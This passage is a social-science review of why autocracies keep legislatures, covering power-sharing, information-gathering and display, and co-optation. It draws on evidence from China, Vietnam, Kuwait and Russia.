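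Challengers' willingness is harder to judge in advance, and scholars of post-colonial Africa disagree about it. Philip Roessler holds that rulers' promises to rivals from other ethnic groups stayed weak even after the rivals had joined the government, so the rivals used their positions to attempt coups. Anne Meng thinks the positions made the promises believable. The answer may depend on the history between the two sides. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine propose that regimes founded by rebels are unusually durable because their leaders had to give commanders real control during a long war. By the time the rebels win, leaders and commanders have years of evidence about how the other side behaves.

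### A forum can also help allies plot

A legislature that helps allies organise against a ruler who cheats can probably also help them organise against one who doesn't. Jack Paine, a political scientist at Emory University, calls the wider problem the *threat-enhancing effect*, meaning that giving people the means to defend their share also improves their chances of taking everything. Chad's warring parties agreed in 1979 to divide the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among themselves and to merge their armies. Before the armies merged, the defence minister attacked the government with his own troops, and by 1982 he had defeated it.

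*The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) models this with a ruler whose opponents are dangerous only in some years. In a dangerous year, the ruler can make a one-off payment or give them a permanent share of the spoils, which also makes them stronger. Fighting destroys part of the prize, so the value of revolting is *p* times what is left. This is similar to *p* − *c*, except that the floor disappears only when *p* reaches zero.

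An invented example shows how a deal can fail. Suppose the opponents are dangerous one year in ten and have a 0.4 chance of winning a fight, a fight destroys a quarter of the spoils, and everyone values next year's spoils at 0.9 of this year's. Revolting then gives the opponents an average of 0.3 of the spoils a year. If the ruler hands over everything in dangerous years and nothing in the others, they average only 0.19, so they revolt. No one-off payment is large enough to prevent this. A guaranteed 14 per cent of the spoils every year would be enough, provided that the ruler still gave up the rest in dangerous years. The ruler would keep 0.7 on average, compared with 0.45 from fighting, and so should accept.

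That calculation leaves out the threat-enhancing effect. Suppose sharing power doubles the opponents' chance of winning to 0.8. They would then accept no less than 0.6, leaving the ruler 0.4. The ruler can get 0.45 by fighting before they grow stronger, so the ruler refuses to share power and the opponents revolt. Both sides would do better with a split somewhere in between, but the opponents now have a commitment problem too, because they can't credibly promise not to use their new strength.

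The result also contradicts the common assumption that rulers put survival before everything else. Paine's ruler wants rents over a lifetime and treats office as a way to get them. Such a ruler may knowingly risk a revolt when preventing it would mean giving up too much in rents.

It is uncertain how far this applies to legislatures. Paine notes that some reforms shift little power, and that opposition members of a legislature are further from the centre of power than senior cabinet ministers. A ruler can therefore give away a seat fairly safely, but the seat also gives its holder little power to threaten the ruler. Boix and Svolik would say that seats still help by spreading information among people who already have that power. That seems the best reply, although allies who know more about one another's grievances are also more likely to succeed if they revolt for other reasons.

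### Divided allies

The argument so far assumes that the ruler's allies have roughly the same interests. José Kaire, then at Arizona State University, argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (2022) that they often don't, and that power-sharing is then of limited use to them. In his account, elites need both power-sharing and *cohesion* to restrain a ruler. By cohesion he means that the regime contains only a few distinct interests.

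Disunity can keep a revolt that would have succeeded from starting. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, and officers who rarely meet party officials may never find out that both groups want the ruler gone. If they do find out, they still have to agree on who takes over. A weak faction has good reason to expect a stronger partner to push it aside after the revolt, so it may feel safer with the present ruler. The stronger faction doesn't trust the weak one either, because it knows the ruler can win that faction over with small concessions.

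Kaire's examples come from earlier work by others. In Uzbekistan, ethnic conflict inside the ruling coalition left its members too suspicious of each other to resist when the leader took power from them. Former Mexican president Miguel de la Madrid recalled that his power "kept increasing" after the regime let in new political forces, because the old guard understood that he now had alternatives.

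To measure all this, Kaire combines the two ingredients in a formula, which he applies to data on 204 autocracies from 1946 to 2017:

elite collective action = power-sharing + (cohesion × power-sharing)

Kaire's indicators of power-sharing include whether the legislature allows real contestation and whether the ruler has a history of dissolving it. A unified military command counts towards cohesion. So does a single legislative chamber, because rulers have used second chambers to set local elites against national ones. If power-sharing is zero, the expression is zero, however united the elites are. Kaire places North Korea near zero, since the leader shares very little power and one party holds nearly all the power that the leader doesn't.

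Kaire writes that factional conflict can leave apparently powerful elites with no influence at all, but the formula gives division a smaller effect. If both of its components ran from 0 to 1, an elite with full power-sharing would score 2 when united and 1 when completely divided, so division could lower its score by at most half. If Kaire's claim is right, the measure probably overstates how well some divided elites can restrain their rulers.

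His argument also implies that the two main uses of a legislature, co-opting outsiders and binding the ruler to allies, conflict. A ruler who gives seats to outsiders to co-opt them adds new factions to the chamber. The generals, ministers and party bosses then share it with people they don't know and may dislike, and the ruler has more potential partners to choose from if any of them causes trouble. De la Madrid's recollection fits this closely. Co-optation may therefore make a legislature less able to bind the ruler, even when every newcomer has a vote and the chamber looks formally stronger.

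## Two views of one-party assemblies: gathering information or displaying strength

In a single-party regime, it is unclear whom the legislature could win over, since no group like Jordan's Muslim Brotherhood can take seats and bargain. In *United Front*, a book on Vietnam's assembly, Paul Schuler argues that such regimes win over possible opponents through the ruling party instead. The binding view has a similar problem, because the most powerful people in Vietnam and China already meet in a Politburo.

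The two remaining explanations are that delegates tell the leadership what citizens want and that the assembly shows citizens how strong and united the leadership is. One assembly can't easily do both, because a delegate who reports bad news in public spoils the display.

### What a ruler can't easily find out

Repression frightens people into hiding their discontent, so a ruler who relies on it may not see trouble coming. Ronald Wintrobe called this the "dictator's dilemma", and Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) re-examined it in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* The ruler's officials are not much help, since citizens' complaints are often about them. A county head whose road project has gone wrong, for example, has good reason to report that the villagers are satisfied.

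A delegate from the same county uses the road but isn't responsible for building it. If several thousand such delegates pass on what they hear, the leadership can learn of a problem while it is still easy to fix. This would be very useful in China, where the official count of "collective public security incidents", such as protests and riots, rose from about 8,700 a year in the early 1990s to 87,000 in 2005. Scholars estimate that there were at least 180,000 in 2010.

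But delegates who are free to speak might also demand things the leadership will never grant, such as competitive elections, and publicize those demands. In *Making Autocracy Work*, Rory Truex argues that China's Communist Party handles this risk through *representation within bounds*. NPC deputies pass on grievances about ordinary matters, such as schools, but stay silent about the Party's own power. The Party, rather than voters, enforces this arrangement by choosing loyal deputies, teaching them what the job involves, and offering them material benefits and the prospect of another term.

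*Testing Representation* (Truex 2016) illustrates how this can work with the example of Zhou Hongyu, a deputy who put forward 212 opinions and motions between 2003 and 2012. Zhou posts his proposals on a website and often turns constituents' emails into new ones. In 2003 he suggested free compulsory schooling in rural areas, but the Ministry of Finance rejected the idea as unaffordable. He worked out the cost with other experts and tried again in 2004, when he reportedly slipped the new version to Premier Wen Jiabao. A 2006 law guaranteed rural children nine years of free schooling. The Party gave Zhou a third term, and state media celebrate him as "cannon mouth Zhou". It is hard to know how much he contributed to the law, which the government may have wanted for its own reasons. If the story about the premier is true, the most important step also took place in private.

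Truex's broader evidence, which he lists in the book's *Conclusion* (2016), comes from several sources:

- **Match with public opinion.** He compared the publicly available proposals of each province's NPC deputies from 2008 to 2012 with measures of opinion there, built from a 2008 national survey and demographic data. The two tended to agree. Deputies also seemed to respond to sudden changes in opinion, except on issues where the regime had strong preferences.
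- **Effect on policy.** In a random sample of opinions that deputies submitted to the provincial congress of Hainan, an island province, about half appeared to have a tangible influence on policy. No opinion in the Hainan data called for political reform.
- **Rewards.** Deputies who kept their seats in the next NPC had about 20 to 50 per cent more public proposals than deputies with similar backgrounds who did not. One more proposal went with a rise of about 2 per cent in the chance of staying on.

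Deputies' proposals match public opinion, so they contain information about citizens, but the leadership may already have had that information. A deputy from a poor farming province may write about irrigation because farmers asked for it, or because the Party had already named it as a priority. The result on rewards has a further weakness, since Truex could count only public proposals. If officials and journalists give more publicity to deputies already in favour, those deputies will seem more active and will also be more likely to keep their seats.

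### China's local congresses

Melanie Manion, a political scientist then at the University of Wisconsin, looked for representation in the congresses below the NPC. Chinese voters directly elect township and county congresses. County congresses elect those of municipalities, which in China are larger than counties, and each level elects the next up to the NPC. *Authoritarian Parochialism* (Manion 2013) draws on 65 interviews and on surveys of 5,130 township, county and municipal delegates in Anhui, Hunan and Zhejiang provinces.

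Delegates in the surveys chose among three descriptions of their role. Sixty per cent chose siding with the majority of their constituents, 23 per cent obeying the Party because it knows people's interests best, and 17 per cent using their own judgement. Half said their most important duty was to solve practical problems for ordinary people. Under 2 per cent said it was to explain official policy, which Kevin O'Brien had found to be delegates' main role in interviews about twenty years earlier.

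Delegates also reported how many local problems they had acted on after hearing from constituents. The table covers delegates with a seat at only one level.

| | Township | County | Municipality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituents per delegate | 726 | 2,742 | 11,203 |
| Problems acted on per year | 7.8 | 7.2 | 22.3 |
| Problems acted on per year, per 1,000 constituents | 10.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Infrastructure, especially roads, was the most common subject and made up 26 per cent of the problems township delegates mentioned. One county delegate told Manion about a plan to widen a road, which would have raised local fees. The highway and transport departments both refused to reconsider. A congress official then sent the delegates to the county's deputy magistrate, who listened to their case and dropped the plan.

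Manion (2015) argues in *Information for Autocrats* that officials listen to people with so little power because of how the Party manages careers. Each level of the Party scores the officials one level below, and serious unrest cancels whatever else an official has achieved. A township head who ignores complaints about a polluted river therefore risks a poor score from superiors, even though voters can do nothing.

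Manion explains why delegates speak up by looking at who they are. Both voters and the Party may nominate candidates, and voters tend to pick long-time residents, whom she calls "good types". The Party can strike these names off the ballot, but an election is void if too few people vote, and a candidate needs a majority of the votes cast. If voters dislike the list, the authorities may have to hold the election again, which would look bad to their superiors. Only 1 to 2 per cent of elections are repeated for this reason, and Manion thinks this is partly because officials leave enough good types on the ballot.

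The figures are delegates' own reports, from provinces that Manion chose partly because she could get access there. In townships where she also surveyed constituents, the two groups roughly agreed on how often they were in touch. But many villagers hadn't voted in the last congress election, and a fairly high proportion couldn't name their delegates. Almén (2016), in a review of *Information for Autocrats*, concludes that representation in these congresses is real but parochial. Local authorities also firmly limit it by suppressing independent candidates, with Beijing's silent approval. Manion estimates that at least 27,000 people have run as independents since 1979.

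This is good evidence that delegates give local officials useful information. But they pass on most of it between sessions, when they visit government offices, and the meetings themselves seem much less useful. At a township session that Manion watched in 1999, delegates made about one proposal or criticism for every two minutes of speaking time, and most were superficial. Her findings therefore explain why the Party wants well-informed local go-betweens better than they explain why it wants thousands of deputies to assemble in Beijing in front of cameras.

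### Why bad news travels better in private

Schuler thinks a single-party legislature exists mainly to display the regime's strength. Almost everyone votes, the regime's candidates win easily, and even controversial laws pass nearly unanimously, which makes the regime look dominant and legitimate. The display has to be public to have any effect, but this also makes criticism dangerous. Since every delegate either belongs to the party or has passed its vetting, an argument in the chamber can look like a split in the party itself.

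Schuler and Truex disagree most sharply on this point. Truex also regards publicity as a risk, but only on sensitive matters, so he thinks deputies can safely talk about schools and roads. Schuler thinks unwelcome news damages the display of strength even when the subject is harmless.

He points out that leaders have quieter ways to get such news, including petitions, online comments, internal polls and confidential reports from state journalists. Suppose half the people in a province are furious about a land tax, but each of them thinks only one person in ten feels the same way. They will protest if they learn that at least a third of the province agrees with them. A confidential poll gives the ruler the true figure without revealing it to the public, while a televised debate could reveal it to both and start a protest.

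Gehlbach and colleagues consider regimes so repressive that the opposition is as unsure of the ruler's popularity as the ruler is. There, an unpopular ruler could lose a lot from an open debate. Quieter ways to gather information are also widely available. The NPC has consulted the public on more than 100 national policy items since 2005, and regulators and regional governments have held thousands of other consultations, according to *China's top priorities*.

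Legislators could report in private too, but Schuler answers that constituents then couldn't check whether their delegate had spoken for them, so the report would be no more reliable than an internal poll. Manion's good types partly answer this, because people who have to drive on the broken road have their own reason to complain about it, even if no one checks. That works well for a township but is much less convincing for a national assembly, whose members represent far more people and whose candidates, in both China and Vietnam, aren't allowed to campaign.

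Truex proposes that the Party, rather than voters, could monitor deputies. Schuler objects that a regime able to tell whether a deputy is reporting accurately must already know what citizens think, and so doesn't need the deputy. This goes too far, because a regime could check a few reports against surveys and rely on the rest. But Truex found only that deputies who submitted more proposals were more likely to get another term, and the number of proposals doesn't show whether a deputy reports accurately.

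Schuler also cites research finding that governance in Vietnam improved where the government abolished local councils. If the councils had supplied information that officials badly needed, abolishing them should have made governance worse.

### Does the display work?

*China's Revolutionary Hope?* (Pei 2010) describes how the authorities clean up Beijing before the March legislative session, while censors keep out bad news and the secret police round up dissidents. These preparations suggest that hearing complaints is not the leadership's main aim.

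Schuler compared survey answers about voting in Vietnam with election returns. Knowing about the candidates made little difference to whether people voted, and he concludes that they vote because the Party mobilises them. In his online survey of Vietnamese citizens, people who received information about the assembly's activities were more likely to see it as a meaningful body that voters choose in competitive elections, and they had a higher opinion of it.

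The online survey shows that publicity can make an assembly more popular. It doesn't show that anybody became more afraid to oppose the Party, which is the effect that *More Than a Rubber Stamp*, The Vietnamese's review of Schuler's book, emphasises. A regime might gain from either effect, but the evidence for increased popularity is better.

A convincing display can also fool the people who stage it. Schuler cites the suggestion that Mikhail Gorbachev took decades of docile debate in the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, as a sign of real public support. If so, that belief may have encouraged the reforms that helped end the regime.

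Some leaders have said they want livelier debate. Julius Nyerere, who ruled single-party Tanzania in the 1960s, complained that legislators hardly used their right to criticise, and Đỗ Mười, a former head of Vietnam's Communist Party, scolded the National Assembly for being docile. Schuler replies that both could have changed the rules to produce more independent legislators but chose not to. That seems fair, though a leader might want a little more criticism without wanting delegates the party can't control.

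### Blaming the ministers

If display were the whole story, Vietnam would not put its query sessions on live television. Schuler accounts for them with a second argument, about who takes the blame when something goes wrong. It works as follows:

1. The Party leadership gives the government real authority over some area of policy, such as state-owned companies.
2. Something in that area goes badly wrong, and citizens find out.
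3. Party leaders let delegates attack the responsible minister in public, or encourage them to.
4. The minister takes the blame, while the Party and the assembly seem to be on the citizens' side.

This can work only if the government is visibly separate from the Party leadership. In Vietnam the two are fairly distinct. China's leaders also tried to separate them in the 1980s, but stopped after the Tiananmen crisis of 1989. Criticizing a Chinese minister is therefore closer to criticizing the Party, so the Party has little reason to give delegates a platform for it.

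China has since moved further in the same direction. In 2023 it announced new Party commissions to oversee finance and science, as the legal scholar Ling Li explained in an interview published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023). She doubts this is a sharp break, because she thinks Deng Xiaoping never gave up the Party's control of the state. Truex said in the same interview that deputies are "extremely tightly constrained" and can represent people on only a few issues. He took that year's session, which lasted eight and a half days, as a sign that the NPC's role had shrunk.

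Schuler's account of how Vietnam's assembly became more active also fits his argument. He found that opponents of the economic reforms, who were strong in Party institutions, pushed for a stronger assembly so that they could challenge the reformers in the government. Many observers had assumed that the reformers were the ones who wanted it. Party leaders later used the assembly to blame the government for policy failures.

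For his most direct test, Schuler (2018) used an automated analysis of the assembly's debates. *Position Taking or Position Ducking?* reports that delegates took positions on issues of wide public concern, but only on those that the Party had delegated to the state. The information view does not easily explain this, because citizens presumably care just as much about a problem when the Party handles it directly. But the Party may well keep the most sensitive issues for itself, in which case delegates who stayed within Truex's bounds would avoid much the same subjects.

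Another difficulty is that the Party doesn't need an assembly to shift blame. It could dismiss a minister, or criticise one in the newspapers. Schuler and Truong (2020) note that social media already helps Vietnam's regime respond more quickly and shift blame to local governments. But criticism may sound more sincere when it comes from someone citizens elected.

### Nguyễn Minh Thuyết asks for a confidence vote

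In early November 2010, Nguyễn Minh Thuyết, a little-known delegate to Vietnam's National Assembly, asked on live television for a vote of confidence in the prime minister and some other government members. State media had already published leaked stories that Vinashin, a state-owned shipbuilder, was more than US$4 billion in debt, and Thuyết said there was evidence of a cover-up. The prime minister was the second-highest-ranking member of the Communist Party, yet nobody punished Thuyết for the speech. In Eritrea and Syria, by contrast, the authorities jailed or killed legislators who had demanded political reform.

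On the information view, Thuyết was alerting the Party to a serious failure in the government, and the Party left him alone because it wants delegates to do this. Punishing him would have taught the others to keep quiet. But the debt was already in the newspapers. Thuyết might still have told the leadership how angry people were, but one delegate's speech is weak evidence of that. The leaders could also have found out without letting the whole country hear the accusation.

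Schuler thinks Party leaders who wanted to hurt the government mobilised delegates to speak for them, on Vinashin and on other heated issues. That would explain why Thuyết attacked the government and spared the Party, why he spoke after the leaks, and why he came to no harm. These facts don't prove that anyone prompted him. A delegate who was just angry might also have attacked only the government, because attacking the Party was too dangerous.

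Display alone does not explain the speech well, since few viewers can have concluded that the leadership was united. Schuler therefore needs the argument about blame, but this makes his theory harder to refute, because it can explain a quiet assembly as displaying unity and a noisy one as deflecting blame. The theory is still testable because it predicts noise on matters that the Party has handed to the government.

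### How to tell the two views apart

Truex and Schuler both expect legislators to stay silent about one-party rule, so this silence does not help us choose between their theories. Observations on which their predictions differ would be more useful.

| What to look at | If delegates mainly supply information | If the assembly mainly displays strength and deflects blame |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless grievance in an area that the Party runs directly | Delegates raise it | Delegates avoid it |
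| When delegates raise a problem | Often before the leadership knows of it | Mostly after leaders have shown that criticism is welcome |
| Where delegates criticise ministers | At least as much in closed meetings as on television | Mainly on television |
| The leadership gets much better opinion polls | It has less use for the assembly | It needs the assembly as much as before |
| Delegates learn more about what their constituents want | They speak up more | They still follow the leadership's cues |

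Researchers have already tried the last of these in Vietnam by giving randomly chosen delegates survey results from their own provinces. Comparing closed meetings with televised ones is harder because an outsider would need records of the closed caucuses.

Different parts of one legislature may also do different jobs. NPC deputies can put grievances in written proposals to government agencies and then applaud on cue in the Great Hall of the People. This division would weaken Schuler's argument that publicity ruins a legislature as a source of information, since the public would see only the applause. But much of his point would stand, because the part that gathers information would be little more than another petition system.

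Schuler predicted that the role of Vietnam's assembly would shrink if the Party took more direct control of the state, for example by making one person both general secretary and president. Testing this could help to settle the matter. If the Party took over an ordinary subject such as school fees, and delegates stopped asking about it although parents complained as much as before, the delegates' silence would be hard to explain on the view that the Party keeps the assembly mainly to hear complaints.

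## Do seats and concessions buy cooperation?

If legislatures buy off potential opponents, their members should receive something of value and support the regime in return. Rulers and legislators both have reasons to hide such deals, so researchers rarely see the whole exchange. They use mostly company accounts to estimate what a seat is worth, and they use votes and protests to assess what the ruler gets.

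### What a seat is worth to a company

More than 500 deputies in China's 2008–2012 congress, about one in six, were chief executives. Comparing their companies with all others would not show what the seat was worth, because the Party probably picks the heads of companies that are already doing well.

Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, dealt with this by using *entropy balancing*. This method gives more weight to some companies without a deputy and less to others, until the group matches the companies with deputies on financial characteristics from before the congress began. Suppose companies with deputies had average sales of 8 billion yuan and the others 3 billion. The method would give more weight to the larger companies without deputies until that group's average was also 8 billion, and would match the other characteristics in the same way. Truex then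 looked at changes within each company over time, so that lasting differences between companies would not be mistaken for an effect of the seat.

He found that a seat was worth an extra 1.5 percentage points in returns each year and 3 to 4 points in operating profit margin. For a company with a billion yuan in sales, the higher margin means 30 to 40 million yuan more in operating profit.

The full congress does little, so the source of this money is not obvious. Truex concluded that most of it came from a "reputation boost" and not necessarily from formal influence over policy. Banks and business partners may take the seat as a sign that the state backs the company. If so, the Party can reward people cheaply, since it only chooses who gets the title and others supply the money. But the title would presumably lose its value if the Party gave it to everyone.

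Matching can only remove differences that appear in the data. A chief executive who had just made a powerful friend might have got both the seat and better business through that friend, in which case the seat added nothing. Even if the seats were valuable, the study doesn't measure what the regime got in return. Voting records wouldn't help, because the congress approves everything, and executives who passed the Party's selection might have been loyal anyway.

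Russia's regional legislatures allow a cleaner comparison because some of their seats are decided by close races. Szakonyi (2017), in *Businesspeople in Elected Office*, used data on 2,703 Russian firms to estimate how a director's winning a regional seat between 2004 and 2013 affected the firm. His method, a *regression discontinuity design*, compares firms whose directors narrowly won with firms whose directors narrowly lost. The two groups of directors are probably much alike, so if their firms later do very differently, the seat is the likely reason. A later version, *Firm-Level Returns from Businessperson Candidacy* (Szakonyi 2020), limited the comparison to single-member districts.

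Winning a seat raised a firm's revenue by 60 per cent and its profitability by 15 per cent over a term in office. Szakonyi found that the gains came from access to bureaucrats, not from looking more respectable to lenders and investors, which is nearly the reverse of Truex's explanation. Both may be right about their own cases, since a regional legislator can perhaps meet the official who grants permits, while an NPC deputy gets a nationally recognised title.

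The gains fell markedly when many businesspeople won seats in the same legislature. This limits how far a ruler can use seats to distribute rents. If members compete for the same favours from the same officials, adding members makes each seat worth less.

It is less clear that any of this is co-optation. Szakonyi's *Politics for Profit* explains businesspeople's decisions to run mainly as firms' responses to economic competition and weak political parties. A firm may put its director into the legislature to get ahead of a competitor, and the ruler may have had no part in the decision. Such a director has something to lose and may be careful not to annoy the governor, but the firm's accounts can't show this. Close races are also, almost by definition, ones the regime had not settled beforehand. A safe seat arranged for an ally could be worth more or less than a seat won in a close race.

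### How Kuwait's members voted

Measuring whether legislators cooperate requires knowing what the regime wanted, which most autocracies don't publish. Kuwait in effect did, because its ministers voted in the National Assembly. Tavana and York had research assistants record from the assembly's transcripts how each person voted on laws passed from 1963 to 2016. They found the votes for 3,337 of the 3,595 laws. Some laws were bundled together, so this came to 2,693 final votes and 168,476 individual entries, including absences. Kuwait requires a recorded vote on every law, so the data aren't skewed towards controversial ones.

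They treat the regime as favouring a law if at least one minister voted for it and none voted against, and as opposing it if at least one voted against and none voted for. Ministers split on only five laws, all in 1963, which is unsurprising since the Emir can dismiss a minister at any time. An elected member who voted the same way as the ministers counts as having cooperated.

Members voted no or abstained in 10 per cent of the votes they cast, compared with about 40 per cent in the US Congress. Tavana and York's main measure leaves out abstentions before April 2007, when a rule change gave them the same effect as a no. On that measure, members sided with the ministers 92 per cent of the time. About 30 per cent of laws passed unanimously. A sizeable bloc voted against the cabinet on others, and a few passed only because ministers could also vote. Ministers missed 45 per cent of votes overall,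 but more of them attended when the elected members were closely divided.

The regime sometimes lost. Tavana and York's *Supplementary materials for “Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes”* list 26 laws, about 1 per cent of the total, that passed although ministers voted against them. Many of these gave money to citizens. In April 2007, for example, 16 ministers opposed a law on payments to students, and the elected members backed it by a margin of 45 votes. The Emir dissolved the assembly within three months of only three of the 26 laws, so members didn't usually lose their seats for defeating the cabinet. The list may overstate the regime's defeats, because for four of the laws the only sign of its opposition is a single minister's vote.

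### What moved the votes

Nobody has a record of what the ruling family paid legislators, though it probably did pay some. In 2011 a Kuwaiti newspaper reported that 17 million dinars, about US$61 million, had gone into one member's bank account, and the scandal helped end that assembly. But a few scandals can't show whether money changes votes in general, so Tavana and York used oil as a stand-in for the money available to the regime. Oil provided 91 per cent of government revenue on average between 1993 and 2015. Its price depends mostly on world demand, so members' behaviour in the assembly can't have changed it.

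Policy concessions are just as hard to observe, because the records don't trace bills from first draft to final vote. Cabinet posts serve as a proxy for them. Kuwait has no formal parties, but many assembly members belong to one of six political groups, such as the Muslim Brotherhood, the national-liberals and the Shia Islamists. The cabinet drafts most laws, so a group with a minister can shape a bill before the assembly sees it, while other groups have to ask for amendments later.

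Tavana and York then compared votes within the same legislative term, allowing for inflation, the type of law and the members' backgrounds. A standard deviation in the table measures how far oil prices or revenues typically differ from their average.

| Change | Rise in votes with the ministers |
|---|---|
| Oil price goes up by one standard deviation | 2.8 percentage points |
| Oil revenue goes up by one standard deviation | 2.3 points |
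| The member's group gains one minister | 1.6 points |
| A minister from the member's group runs the ministry that the law concerns | 5.3 points |

In a chamber with 50 elected members, two or three points is about one extra vote. But members opposed the ministers only 8 per cent of the time to begin with, so a rise in oil prices of this size would remove roughly a third of the opposing votes. Members of the six groups were about 4 points less likely than others to side with the ministers, and one minister made up more than a third of that difference.

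The oil result is consistent with payments buying cooperation, but there are other possible explanations. People may be happier with the government in good years. Tavana and York controlled for inflation, which only partly addresses this. A government with more money can also propose more generous laws, and a member who votes for higher pensions may want higher pensions. Tavana and York count benefits to a member's constituents as one way of distributing rents, so they would not regard this as a rival explanation, but it is very different from paying members personally. The data also contain far fewer than 82,386 independent tests of oil's effect, because everyone who votes in a given month faces the same oil price.

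The evidence on ministers is better, mainly because Tavana and York tested another explanation for it. Members were more cooperative when a minister from their group ran the relevant ministry, which Tavana and York could check for laws on religious affairs, housing, education and the workings of government. This is what one would expect if the group had already got some of what it wanted into the bill. Members were no more cooperative when a minister from their group was present and voting, which counts against the idea that ministers win votes just by being in the room, as a party whip does, without having changed the bill.

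Two cases from Kuwait fit this pattern. In 1996, after resisting for years, the cabinet worked with Islamist legislators on a law that ended mixed-sex classes at Kuwait University. In 2008, the government gave a member of a Shia Islamist group the ministry of public works and a post overseeing municipal affairs. Observers expected the new minister to license more halls for Shia ceremonies and the group's legislators to support the cabinet in exchange.

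But the Emir chose when to appoint these ministers, and he may have picked people from groups that were already becoming friendlier. In that case, the appointments didn't cause the votes. When Tavana and York compared each member only with that member's own record, the estimated effect of an extra minister fell from 1.6 points to about 1. It also isn't certain that a ministry is a policy concession, because a group might value it for its funds or for the chance to write laws. According to Tavana and York's supplementary materials, Salafis used their influence over the ministry of religious endowments to send money to fellow Salafis in Cambodia and Indonesia.

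### Which members respond to which benefit

Tavana and York expected the two benefits to influence different members. A member who joined a political group presumably cares about policy, and should be harder to win over with money than one who stands for no particular programme. They therefore tested whether oil had a smaller effect on the votes of group members, who cast 42 per cent of the total.

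Oil revenue had a larger effect on members without a group than on group members, though how much larger is unclear. Tavana and York's article puts the effect on group members at less than half the effect on other members. The full results in their supplementary materials give 1.7 points for group members and 2.7 for the others, which is nearly two-thirds. When they used the oil price instead of revenue, the effects were almost the same, at 2.6 and 2.9 points. So money seems to move both kinds of member, and those without a group somewhat more. This measure can't test the reverse, whether members without a group care less about policy concessions, because they have no group that could gain a minister.

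If some members care mostly about policy, a ruler can't rely on money alone. Kuwait's Emir appears to have offered cabinet posts too. When the six groups held more of the assembly, they also tended to hold more of the cabinet, although no rule required it (the correlation across terms is 0.5). Elections therefore seem to have had some effect on who drafted the laws. But a left-populist bloc, which saw itself as the real opposition, refused to join the cabinet from 1999 to 2008.

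None of this shows how much power the members had. Members might vote yes because they were paid, because they feared the Emir would dissolve the assembly, or because the ministers had already rewritten the bill to suit their group. The recorded vote is the same in all three cases, though the first two would suggest a weak assembly and the third a strong one.

The data also cover only laws that passed, and the speaker of Kuwait's assembly seldom held a final vote on a bill that would lose. A bill that the cabinet dropped because members opposed it would be good evidence of their influence, but it would not appear in the data. A bill that most members wanted but the regime kept off the agenda would also be missing. A rate of 92 per cent is therefore consistent with either substantial bargaining or very little. It also did not stop the Emir from suspending the assembly in 2024.

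### Posts and protests in Russia

Many rulers worry more about hostile crowds than hostile votes. Reuter and Robertson (2015), in *Legislatures, Cooptation and Protest in Contemporary Authoritarian Regimes*, argue that the main use of a legislature is to keep opposition supporters off the streets. Opposition politicians receive well-placed jobs in the chamber, with chances to enrich themselves, and in return they stop mobilising their followers. Reuter and Robertson contrast this with the idea that legislatures calm people by representing them, since on their account the followers need not get anything.

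They tested the argument on Russia's 83 regional legislatures, using data on who held the leadership posts and two new datasets of opposition protests. The results support the argument and suggest that handing out such posts may help autocratic regimes last longer. Unlike the research on companies, this study measures both what the regime gave and what it got back.

Nobody assigned the posts at random, which weakens this evidence. *Inside or Outside the System* (Turovsky 2012) describes how differently Russia's regions treated the Communists, the country's largest opposition party. In some regions the party had posts, rents and influence, while in others the authorities shut it out almost completely. A governor might prefer to give posts to a local branch that was already on good terms with the regime. That branch would have protested little anyway, so the post's effect would look larger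 than it is. But if governors gave posts to the most troublesome branches, the effect would be underestimated.

Turovsky also shows how little power came with these posts. Of 33 regional governors who were Communists or had the party's backing when they won office between 1993 and 2001, only six were still governors by 2012, and five of those had joined United Russia, the ruling party. The authorities kept executive office, which controls the money, for people who changed sides, and left the opposition some room in the legislatures. Communist leaders usually accepted what they were offered and saw it as an achievement for the party.

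In a master's thesis, *Reducing Protest Through Elite Co-optation?*, Dollbaum (2016) studied Russia's large protests of December 2011 to March 2012. He compared the number of committee chairs and deputy speakerships each opposition party held in a region with the number of protests it organised and activists it brought to demonstrations. For the Liberal Democrats and A Just Russia, holding more posts was associated with clearly lower numbers of both. For the Communists, the biggest of the three parties, posts made hardly any difference. If Dollbaum is right, giving out posts failed to restrain the biggest party when the regime most needed it to. However, one wave of protest is limited evidence, and posts may do more to keep a party quiet in ordinary years.

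Later work on Russia helps explain when such parties break ranks. *Getting the Opposition Together* (Armstrong, Reuter and Robertson 2020) found that parties with a recognised place in the system were most likely to protest alongside groups outside it when the issue was of fundamental importance to the parties' own supporters. This makes sense for party leaders, since a leader who stays out of a protest over the issue supporters care about most may lose them, and a governor has little reason to offer a post to a politician without supporters.

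## Do delegates speak for anyone? Evidence from Vietnam

A Russian governor has reason to court politicians who have supporters. In Vietnam, the authorities approve every candidate before voters see the ballot, so it is less clear whom a delegate could speak for. Yet the co-optation view and the information view both depend on delegates raising somebody's complaints. Vietnam is a good place to check whether delegates do this, because the National Assembly posts transcripts of its query sessions online and its library has helped researchers run experiments on sitting delegates.

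### Who asks the questions

Malesky and Schuler collected the transcripts of four query sessions from the assembly elected in 2007, in which delegates put 776 questions to 13 members of the government, including the prime minister. They classed 31 per cent of the questions as critical, meaning that the question passed negative judgement on a minister, a ministry or the government as a whole. Delegates raised a local issue in 17 per cent of the questions and mentioned voters or their constituency in 20 per cent.

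Some questions were specific. Lê Như Tiến, a delegate from Quảng Trị province, told the planning minister that only a fifth of 13,474 state-funded projects were complete, and asked what the minister would do about the waste. Lê Văn Diết, from the Mekong Delta, asked what he could tell rice farmers if the trade ministry failed to find a new export contract.

But only 162 of the 493 delegates asked anything. The Vietnamese call the others *nghị gật*, or "nodding delegates". In Britain, 36 per cent of members of parliament asked no oral question in the 1988–89 session. British members have far more opportunities to ask, since Vietnam holds query sessions only twice a year. Still, lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because one Vietnamese delegate, Danh Út, asked 20 questions, 12 of them critical.

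Malesky and Schuler then estimated how delegates' behaviour varied with who had nominated them and whether they served full time, controlling for age, education, career and province. A delegate who never spoke counts as zero in every column.

| Kind of delegate | Number of delegates | Questions asked | Share critical | Share on local issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local nominee, full-time | 67 | 2.5 | 26% | 16% |
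| Local nominee, part-time | 273 | 0.8 | 10% | 4% |
| Central nominee, full-time | 73 | 0.9 | 9% | 6% |
| Central nominee, part-time | 80 | 0.9 | 10% | 2% |

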